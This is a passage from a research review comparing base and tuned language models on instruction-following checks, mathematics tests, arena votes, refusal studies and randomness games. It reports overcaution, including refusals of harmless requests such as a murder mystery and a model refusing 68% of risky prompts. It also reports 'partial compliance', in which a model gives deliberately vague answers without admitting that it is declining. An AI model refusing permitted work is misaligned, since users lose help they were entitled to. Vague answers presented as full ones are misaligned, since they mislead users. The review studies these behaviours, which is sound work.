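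Olmo 3 7B lost more of its gain on news. Its base checkpoint scored about the same in both domains, 41.8% on Reddit posts and 39.1% on news. Supervised training on both domains and DPO on Reddit preferences raised its score by 46.0 points on Reddit posts but only 27.8 on news.

PPO training on Reddit posts lowered Llama's win rate in that domain from 59.6% to 44.3%, about level with the base checkpoint, but raised its score on news. The researchers attribute this partly to PPO's known instability in training.

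DPO also lowered Llama's win rate on news when the training data came from the news domain. A larger model wrote news summaries, which the researchers used first for supervised training and then as the preferred answers in DPO. The win rate fell from 83.4% after supervised training to 78.5% after DPO. With a tenth of the data, it fell from 83.7% to 77.1%.

In another experiment, the models were trained on answers from an engineering forum and tested on questions from a cooking forum. Llama's base checkpoint beat the human reference answer 61.4% of the time. After supervised training and DPO on the engineering data, its win rate was about 62%. When the supervised stage included both forums, the win rate was 58.8%, slightly below the base checkpoint's.

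A base checkpoint can win most of these comparisons because each response is judged against a Reddit comment. In one example, a user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey serve a purpose. The reference comment only recommended putting potatoes there. The base checkpoint opened with "Thanks", as if replying in a thread, and then explained that the vegetables flavour the gravy. The DPO version wrote a long paragraph about sticking, smoke and oven fires.

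Karouzos and colleagues suspected that their judge scored engineering-style answers about cooking too highly, so they instructed a second judge to penalise that style. With the second judge, the win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering answers fell by 3.8 points, while that of a DPO model trained on a larger model's cooking answers rose by 3.5. They do not report the base checkpoint's score with the second judge, so it is unclear whether the engineering-trained model would still have matched it.

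## Instructions and answers that a program can check

Every preference benchmark depends on a judge, so a lower score after tuning may reflect the judge's preferences rather than worse answers. Some tests avoid judges by using a short program to check each answer, for example whether it stays within a word limit or gives the correct number for a problem. These tests measure whether tuning changed how well a model follows instructions or solves problems, but not whether people would like its answers.

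### How IFEval checks an answer

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted an alternative to human evaluation, which is slow and expensive, and to model judges, which may be biased. Each of IFEval's 541 prompts combines a request with one or more of 25 types of checkable instruction, such as "write in more than 400 words".

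The UK government's evaluation page for *IFEval* shows part of a prompt that requires the model to use no commas and to highlight at least three sections with titles. A program searches the answer for commas and counts the highlighted sections and the words. An answer whose only fault is one comma passes two of the three checks but fails under the stricter prompt-level score, which requires all three. A "loose" version of each score first removes things like an opening line, so a comma in a greeting doesn't count against the answer.

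None of these checks tests whether the answer makes sense. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords. The model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never mentioned flowers or prices. A judge would reject that answer, but would probably overlook a forbidden comma in a good one.

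Recent models have nearly solved IFEval. *PrefPO* (2026) gives scores of 81.3% for GPT-4o, 87.2% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for GPT-5.

### Small changes after preference tuning

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran IFEval before and after several kinds of tuning. Their starting checkpoint, labeled "Base", is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had already been instruction-tuned. Their own method, DMAPO, collects answers from the model itself, has three model evaluators grade them, and trains only on the 3.45% that all three rate clearly good or clearly bad.

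| Version | IFEval, whole prompts | IFEval, single instructions | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 52.7% | 65.2% | 7.41 |
| Supervised tuning | 52.3% | 63.5% | 6.71 |
| DPO | 54.9% | 66.5% | 7.08 |
| DMAPO | 57.3% | 67.2% | 7.50 |

With 541 prompts, the standard error of a score near 53% is about 2.1 points. The paper's error margins, all below one point, cover only the variation between four training runs. Chance could therefore explain the changes after supervised tuning and DPO, and the gains of 0.8 to 1.6 points from five other methods. DMAPO's gain of 4.6 points is more convincing.

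DPO and supervised tuning both lowered the MT-Bench grade without clearly making the model worse at following instructions. The same happened with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where all seven methods raised the IFEval score by 0.1 to 0.7 points and lowered the MT-Bench grade by 0.05 to 0.30. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that the judge gave the tuned models lower grades for ignoring instructions.

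The choice of training data can also affect instruction following and answer quality differently. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a smaller, better selection of examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave the best IFEval scores.

### Training for mathematical reasoning

Training a model to reason at length can make it follow instructions less reliably. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark built from 420 mathematics problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. Each problem comes with one to three constraints, such as answering in Chinese, using only lower-case letters or ending with a set phrase. The main score is the share of answers that meet every constraint, whether or not the solution is correct. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B,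 scored only 50.7%.

To measure the effect of training, the researchers started from four Qwen2.5 models, apparently base checkpoints, since none has "Instruct" in its name. Some versions learned from about 18,000 worked solutions by a stronger model, some had reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for correct answers, and some had both. The largest changes were in Qwen2.5 7B:

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | All constraints met | Average mathematics score |
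|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Worked solutions, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL only, with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Training on worked solutions halved how often the model followed instructions, a drop well beyond chance. The other three models started near 10% and changed by about two points at most. Eleven of their twelve scores went down, but each change is small enough that it could be due to chance.

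The Qwen2.5 7B checkpoint scored higher than the versions trained from it, with no judge involved. But it broke at least one constraint in five out of six answers, and the training rewarded correct mathematics rather than answers people prefer.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning weakens instruction following because it puts more text between the constraint and the final answer. They tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all constraints in 59.3% of its answers, up from 43.8%, so it had been able to meet them in many of the cases where it had failed. However, its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

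### Rewarding models for passing the checks

A developer who wants a model to follow instructions more reliably can use the program's result as the training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this and measured how it affected judged quality. They also wrote a harder test, IFBench, because they thought many models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

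The researchers took Tülu 3 8B after its DPO stage and trained it with GRPO, giving a reward for each constraint the program confirmed.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO (starting checkpoint) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Same, with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

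The model became much better at following instructions, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.2 points. That drop is far too large to be chance and cancels more than half of the gain from DPO, though the paper describes it as slight harm. Scores on mathematics and knowledge tests fell by only one to two points.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, but showed it the prompts without their constraints. It gave higher grades to the answers from before the training. That comparison is a little unfair, because an answer that follows a constraint can look odd when the constraint is hidden. But AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, so the drop there suggests that the training also made the model's ordinary answers worse.

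As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. An answer that met its constraints earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The run with the reward model stopped after 1,100 steps rather than the typical 2,000, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

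DPO taught instruction following less effectively than GRPO. Training the same starting checkpoint with DPO, on pairs of answers in which one followed the instructions and the other did not, lowered its IFEval score slightly, from 81.1 to 79.7. GRPO on the same prompts raised the starting checkpoint's score to 89.7.

They also applied the constraint training directly to base checkpoints. Qwen2.5 7B reached 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K. A model can therefore follow most of IFEval's instructions and still lose almost every AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-4 Turbo.

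The paper gives no scores for these base checkpoints before training. It lists them as impossible to evaluate because they have no chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's turn from the model's. This is a limit of the test procedure, since a plain-text prompt like URIAL can supply such a layout. How well a prompted base checkpoint would do on IFBench is still unknown.

### What a ban on commas does to an answer

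Obeying a constraint can also make an answer worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work, and then added one of eight restrictions on wording. These included bans on commas, colons, the word "the" and bullet points. GPT-4o graded each model's restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, from 1 to 10, on how thoroughly each covered the topic.

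The restrictions lowered the average grade of each of the seven tuned models by 17.4% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the worst affected, normally explained vaccines in 402 words with seven numbered steps. When it could not use the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

The researchers repeated the test on three base checkpoints. In the table, the last column shows how often the judge preferred the unrestricted answer.

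| Model | Unrestricted grade | Restricted grade | Change | Unrestricted preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 6.36 | 5.88 | −8% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 8.89 | 6.59 | −26% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 6.01 | 5.33 | −11% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 8.28 | 6.84 | −17% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 5.82 | 6.23 | +7% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 8.97 | 4.66 | −48% | 100% |

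The base checkpoints' grades changed less, but they started about two to three points lower. Under restrictions, the tuned Llama and Mistral models still had higher grades than their base checkpoints. The order reversed only for Qwen, with 4.66 for the tuned model and 6.23 for the base checkpoint. This reversal is uncertain because the judge graded each answer next to another from the same model and never compared tuned answers with base ones.

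Some base checkpoints also had large losses that don't show in the averages. When the researchers banned the word "the", the base versions of Llama and Mistral lost 23% and 24%, about as much as the tuned versions. The base Mistral model lost quality under seven of the eight restrictions.

A base checkpoint may also score about the same because it ignores the restriction. The researchers report that two of the tuned models followed it 94% and 96% of the time on average, but they give no such figures for base checkpoints, so a small change in a base checkpoint's quality could mean either that it wrote well without commas or that it kept using them.

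The tuned models do lose content when their answers are restricted. Ten people with scientific training compared the answers without knowing which were restricted, and they graded the restricted ones lower for thoroughness, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. These figures are close to the model judge's. Grades for information also fell more than grades for concision and readability.

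A judge that grades one answer at a time could easily miss the problem. GPT-4o mini lowered Llama's grades by 3.5% when it graded answers separately and by 23.4% when it graded both together. MT-Bench, which usually grades answers separately, may understate such losses.

### Do tuned models depend on answer templates?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think tuning teaches a small set of answer templates, such as a friendly opening followed by a numbered list with bold headings. If a restriction blocks a common part of a template, the model falls back on a short, plain answer. They call this a planning failure because the model could still write a full answer that obeys the restriction.

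The researchers' best evidence is a test in which the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer under the restriction. Llama's rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the restriction applied from the start. Mistral's figure rose from 52% to 91%, and Qwen's from 13% to 59%. The models could therefore write much longer answers under the restriction. However, the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, and the researchers do not report what happens when the original prompt includes it too.

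Restricting only the opening also had a large effect. With a prompt that ruled out opening phrases such as "Certainly!", Qwen's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113 and its grade fell by 40%, while Llama's grade fell by 18%. This fits the template explanation well, because the prompt did not restrict the rest of the answer.

Other results fit less well. A ban on bullet points and numbered lists removes the most visible part of the template, yet it did the least damage of the eight restrictions to Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Adding it to a ban on commas even improved the answers:

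| Tuned model | No commas | No commas or bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −31% | −27% |
| Mistral 7B | −24% | −11% |
| GPT-4o mini | −42% | −27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −71% | −51% |

Blocked templates are probably not the whole problem, since blocking more of the template helped. A likely reason is that the bullet-point restriction also included the instruction to write "in flowing prose paragraphs", which suggests a longer answer. Tuned models may respond to an unusual ban with a short answer unless the prompt calls for a full one. Adding "answer in detail" to the comma ban would be a simple way to test this.

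The researchers also looked for signs of the fallback inside the models by fitting a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the length of the answer from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. In five tuned models, the probe explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. Its predictions were worst for the model that lost the least quality and among the best for the one that lost the most.

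This evidence is weaker than it looks because a probe that only detected whether a prompt contained a ban would already predict length fairly well. Two thirds of the prompts contained one, and those prompts usually led to shorter answers. Such a probe would also do better in models that shorten their answers more. In base checkpoints, the actual probe did worse than always guessing the average length, but there were only 30 samples for those checkpoints, compared with 120 for tuned models.

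*Inverse IFEval* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that tuning creates rigid habits. It tests whether models can break conventions of their training, for example by giving advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. On the formatting questions, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 21.7%, while the version that reasons before answering scored 57.9%. Reasoning seems to help here, unlike in MathIF, where the researchers trained small models on mathematics alone. The benchmark includes no base checkpoints, so it can't show that tuning caused the habits.

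### Mathematics problems without worked examples

Problems with known answers also make it possible to compare models without judging their style. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base checkpoints with their tuned versions on GSM8K. Each model attempted each problem 20 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The table shows five of the pairs.

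| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples in the prompt, the base checkpoint led in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight worked examples, that lead fell to 3.86 points, and the tuned version led in half of the pairs. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns.

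The required answer format is a more likely cause of the low scores. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer inside a JSON object, while the base checkpoints wrote freely and a second model extracted their answers. Without examples, the tuned version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3 0.6B. Kimi K2 is surely not worse at primary-school arithmetic, so something in the procedure must have lowered its score. With examples, it scored 95.8% with no change to its weights.

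The sampling method also favoured the base checkpoints. Their 20 attempts each began with a different token, which led to varied solutions. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the attempts nearly identical. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

With 20 copies of the same attempt, the chance stays at 10%. The researchers left it to future work to use one sampling method for both kinds of model.

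Results on MATH500 show how much the scoring program can matter. The base checkpoint of Qwen3 14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points with one program, but by only 0.8 with another that scored the same answers. For Qwen3 8B, a lead of 12.4 points disappeared.

Munjal and colleagues also tested the models on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 medical calculations. When given no examples, base checkpoints outscored their tuned versions in six of the eight pairs. With one example they did so in seven, so here an example did not close the gap. Kimi K2's base checkpoint, for instance, scored 89.4% with one example, and its tuned version scored 74.8%.

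These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The base checkpoints of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B come from different developers but have identical scores in six of the seven question categories. The one-example scores for the base Qwen3 0.6B also match the no-example scores for the base Qwen3 8B in every category, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Lucky guesses may account for some of the base checkpoints' lead. Without examples, the base Qwen3 0.6B solved 93% of the diagnosis questions but only 37% of those on physical measurements. Medical diagnostic scores are often small whole numbers, which 20 varied attempts can easily match by chance.

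## Refusals and votes from chatbot users

Safety training teaches a model to decline some requests. When the model refuses a request on a preference benchmark, the judge usually prefers an opponent's answer. A tuned model can therefore lose points for doing what its developers intended, while a base checkpoint that attempts every request avoids this penalty.

Whether the lost points reflect a fault in the model depends on why it declined. Refusing to explain how to break into someone's computer is justified, but the benchmark gives no credit for the harm avoided. If the model refuses a harmless request, as Llama 2's chat version did with a murder mystery, the lower score does reflect a fault. A model may also honestly admit that it doesn't know something, such as today's gold price, but a judge may still prefer a confident guess.

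### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes on single-prompt conversations to study how voters react to refusals. Pasch searched for replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", labelled 3,500 responses by hand, and trained a classifier on those to label the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the responses held back for testing.

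Pasch calls a refusal ethical if the model declines a request over safety, law or morals, and technical if the model cites its own limits, such as a lack of live data. If the model expresses a reservation but still attempts the task, the response counts as a disclaimer.

| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
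| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The last column is the best evidence because it compares a refusal with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. The other columns include cases where both models refused, which probably explains many of the ties. Models that refuse often might also be worse in other ways, but an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long their answers were and how closely those answers matched the prompt.

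The ethical refusals in Pasch's study include both justified and mistaken ones. To separate them roughly, Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the votes on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones, so voters were slightly more tolerant when the reason for refusing was clear. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

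A prompt can be harmful without triggering the tool, so 70% is not an estimate of how many refusals were mistaken. Pasch also splits the flagged prompts by topic, but the percentages for sexual content and violence are identical, as are those for the two categories of illegal activity, possibly because of a copying error.

### Model judges are more lenient

In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among human voters. Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that the judges' safety training leads them to favor refusals.

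The win rates exaggerate the difference between people and the model judges, because people declare ties much more often. GPT-4o gave ethical refusals almost the same share of losses as people did, but far more wins and fewer ties. The last two columns below show how much lower refusals score than ordinary answers when a tie counts as half a win.

| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Tied | Lost | Penalty for ethical refusal | Penalty for technical refusal |
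|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 8% | 41% | 51% | 23 points | 16 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | 10 points | 16.5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | 17 points | 23 points |

On this measure, both model judges are still more lenient than people towards ethical refusals, though by less than the win rates suggest. Neither is more lenient than people towards technical refusals. Pasch's regression, which accounts for whether the opponent also refused, gives the same order of leniency. An ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

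AlpacaEval therefore probably penalises ethical refusals less than Arena does, although Pasch did not test AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Length control could reduce the penalty further, because refusals tend to be short.

The effect on a model's overall score also depends on how often it refuses. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the responses in Pasch's data, so with a 23-point penalty they would lower an average model's score by

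0.027 × 23 ≈ 0.6 points

A model that refused 10% of prompts would lose 2.3 points with human voters and 1 point with GPT-4o. Even if every refusal counted as a loss, a model that would otherwise win half its comparisons would have to refuse 7% of AlpacaEval's prompts, or 56 of the 805, to lose 3.5 points. A weaker model has fewer wins to lose, so it would have to refuse more often. Refusals can explain a small drop after tuning, but they can explain a large drop only if the model refuses many ordinary requests.

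### Partial answers

Votes can't show how people would have reacted to a different refusal of the same request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different refusals in an experiment with 480 participants, who rated 3,840 responses in total. Each participant received a neutral question and an invented reason for asking it. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to use the jokes against particular groups.

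GPT-4o had written five kinds of response to each question:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offers help with a safer, related topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on, and doesn't mention refusing
- full compliance

Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. They liked full compliance best, whether the invented reason for the request was harmless or malicious. Partial compliance came next, with less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. Refusals that gave a reason or an alternative fell between partial compliance and direct refusal. Whether the response matched the participant's expectations had the largest effect on the ratings, and the invented reason had almost none.

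The wording of a refusal also seems to matter. In Pasch's Arena data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher win rate, although longer refusals may differ in other ways too.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that appears cooperative, so some participants may have rated it highly because they didn't notice what was missing. The participants were also all in the United States and were acting out an assigned motive. People who really needed the information might be less satisfied with a vague answer.

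The researchers also tested five reward models and GPT-4o as judges of the same kinds of response. These judges often scored partial compliance lowest of the four ways of declining, and several ranked direct refusal first when the prompt included a malicious motive. Preference tuning with such a reward model would teach a style of refusal that people dislike, so the tuned model could lose more votes than it needs to lose to follow its safety rules. Consistent with this, the nine language models they tested seldom used partial compliance.

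### Admissions of not knowing

A model can also lose votes by declining to guess. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies to factual questions. Some replies were true and some were false. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 replies were statements that the system was unable to answer, sometimes with a brief reason.

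Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals on average, and true answers scored 0.75 points higher than false ones. Participants rated false answers 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, so they had some sense that something was wrong, but they still found false answers more satisfying than refusals.

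With two refusals, a short explanation, such as saying that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

These results probably overstate how much participants dislike honest uncertainty, because every question had a known answer and the researchers left out obscure topics. Participants could reasonably expect a good system to answer them. Refusals also had no clear effect on participants' overall ratings of the system. A benchmark that compares individual answers may therefore penalise admissions of ignorance more than users would when choosing an assistant.

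Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could reward guessing. They recommend separately measuring the accuracy of answers, the appropriateness of refusals and user satisfaction. If tuning makes a model guess less often, its preference score could fall while its accuracy on the questions it answers rises.

### Chance refusals of the same prompt

Outside an arena, simply comparing refused and answered requests can mislead, because people who send risky prompts may behave differently whatever the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tries to remove this problem by using the randomness of sampling. Given the same prompt, a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so chance partly decides which users get a refusal. Kireyev used public logs of conversations with 15 models and measured whether the user sent another message after the first reply.

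The analysis covers prompts that a moderation tool rated at least slightly risky. From the text of the prompt and its risk score, statistical models estimate e, the probability that the language model refuses, and m, the probability that the user continues if it answers. Y is 1 if the user did continue and 0 otherwise. With N refused conversations, the estimated effect of a refusal is

effect = (1/N) · [ Σ_refused (Y − m) − Σ_answered (e / (1 − e)) · (Y − m) ]

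The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects for errors in m, giving more weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse.

One prompt, for example, asked GPT-4 Turbo for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The prompt appears ten times in the logs; the model refused it nine times and answered it once. In one of the refused conversations, m was 0.293 and the user stopped, so it adds −0.293 to the first sum. Over all 36,410 conversations with this version of GPT-4 Turbo, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 13.4 percentage points.

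Kireyev estimated the effect for 19 combinations of model and user group, 13 of them with reasonable precision. Seven of the 13 showed a clear drop, and six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of these results.

| Model and users | Effect of a refusal on continuing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, base checkpoint | +0.3 points | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| Koala 13B | −3.1 points | −6.4 to +0.2 |
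| Vicuna 13B | −7.1 points | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 points | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4o, general users | −7.6 points | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, sample with more risky prompts | −2.9 points | −4.4 to −1.5 |

For Koala, a simple comparison would have suggested a drop of 21 points instead of 3, mostly because users who sent riskier prompts were less likely to continue even when they got an answer. The adjustment mattered much less for the early GPT-4 versions.

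Vicuna and Koala are both tuned versions of LLaMA 13B, which allows a rare comparison with a base checkpoint. Even without this tuning, LLaMA refused about 24% of the risky prompts, the same share as Vicuna. Its refusals had no measurable effect on whether users continued. Kireyev considers this consistent with users reacting against refusals mainly in safety-tuned models. However, one model is limited evidence, and when a different classifier labelled the refusals, the effect of LLaMA's refusals became a small but statistically significant drop of 2.4 points. People who chose to talk to a base checkpoint may also have expected less from it.

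The method still assumes that the prompt's text and risk score capture everything that affects both refusals and users' behaviour. It also measures something different from a vote. After a refusal, 58% of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. Many users who continued were therefore unhappy with the reply, so the estimates probably understate dissatisfaction.

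The method works worst for the most cautious models because they leave few answered prompts to compare. Llama 2 13B Chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and Kireyev excluded it from the main results because the estimate for it was too imprecise. Across all its conversations, 22% of its replies were refusals. Given the penalties Pasch found among human voters, a model with that refusal rate would lose about 3.5 to 5 points in an arena.

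### What arena ratings leave out

Arena voters choose their own prompts, so a model's rating depends partly on how many of them ask for things it refuses, and could change with the mix of prompts even if the model stayed the same. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to model both whether users send risky prompts and which answers they prefer. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which helped weaker open models compete on risky prompts.

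A vote also doesn't record whether an answer could hurt someone else. A voter may prefer the model that explains how to commit a crime, and that vote counts like any other. When a safety-tuned model loses such votes, its rating falls even though the training worked. Lin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by grading safety separately, but most preference benchmarks give one score.

Public arenas rarely include base checkpoints, so their votes seldom compare an aligned model with its own base checkpoint. Arena users also see only the versions that developers choose to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere and several universities and institutes, criticises Arena for letting some developers test private versions and publish only selected scores. It also finds that developers had unequal access to Arena data and that Arena withdrew many models without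 notice.

Arena replied that private testing has little effect on the ratings. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. On the Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead is expected to win 51.6% of the time instead of 50%. Selecting the best-scoring version would make tuning look more successful than it was, so this selection is more likely to hide a drop in score after tuning than to create one.

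## Tasks that reward variety or human likeness

Base checkpoints often do better than aligned models on tests of how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and on tests of how well it predicts what people do. A single preference score can't show either. Most of these tests are not preference benchmarks, so a base checkpoint's lead on them does not mean that people like its answers better.

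West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran several such tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each base checkpoint with Meta's Instruct model and three Tülu 3 checkpoints, taken after instruction tuning, DPO, and the final reinforcement learning stage.

### Random numbers

West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base checkpoints spread their answers fairly evenly, although 7 was the most common. The tuned models gave 7 much more often, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base checkpoints' answers, on a chi-squared measure.

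West and Potts raised the temperature of each tuned 8B model until its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base checkpoint's. The tuned models' answers were still less evenly distributed than the base checkpoint's, because much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers.

When asked for ten numbers at once, all the models came closer to an even spread, and the three 70B Tülu versions came closer than the base checkpoint. The Tülu versions did this partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from 0 to 10 contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, but a sequence without repeats was the most common result for every tuned model. The base checkpoints most often produced three repeats, as a random process does.

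Later work confirms the pattern for single numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the whole probability distribution instead of sampling from it, and the distribution was less uniform after instruction tuning in all 15 usable pairs of models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the main model picked 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of calls when asked for one from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

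### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

Computers can generate random numbers without a language model, so West and Potts treat the number test as a diagnostic. They also tested two games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that used the model's probabilities for its next move to play against the most likely one. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place each round and the opponent searched one place.

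The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base checkpoint | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, instruction-tuned | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
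| Tülu 3, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base checkpoint did best in all four columns, but its play was still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, its most likely move usually had a probability of about 50%, while the ideal is one third. The tuned models gave one move a probability near 100% in some rounds, and they were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

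In rock-paper-scissors, instruction tuning lowered Tülu's score by 4 to 6 points, and DPO lowered it by another 10 to 13. In hide-and-seek, instruction tuning had the larger effect, lowering the score by 45 to 52 points, and DPO lowered it by another 32 to 36.

The size of these losses depends on an opponent that can read the model's probabilities. A model wouldn't normally face such an opponent, since human players can't do this. West and Potts ran the games only at a temperature of 1, so the results don't show whether a higher temperature would have helped. They add that worse play may be good for safety, because people tend to use mixed strategies in competitive and sometimes deceptive situations.

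### Original, pleasant or preferred

The poem experiment includes a real preference vote. West and Potts prompted the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday topics and kept only outputs of the right length. They then held contests on four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), each with five randomly chosen poems from each of three models: the base checkpoint, Llama Instruct and the final Tülu 3.

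Paid raters compared the poems in pairs. Some judged which poem was more original, some which was more pleasant, and some which they preferred. West and Potts kept these tasks separate to avoid leading the raters. They used 60 comparisons to rank the 15 poems in each contest, then counted how often each model wrote the winning poem.

| Question | Base checkpoint | Llama Instruct | Tülu 3 | Correlation with preference |
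|---|---|---|---|---|
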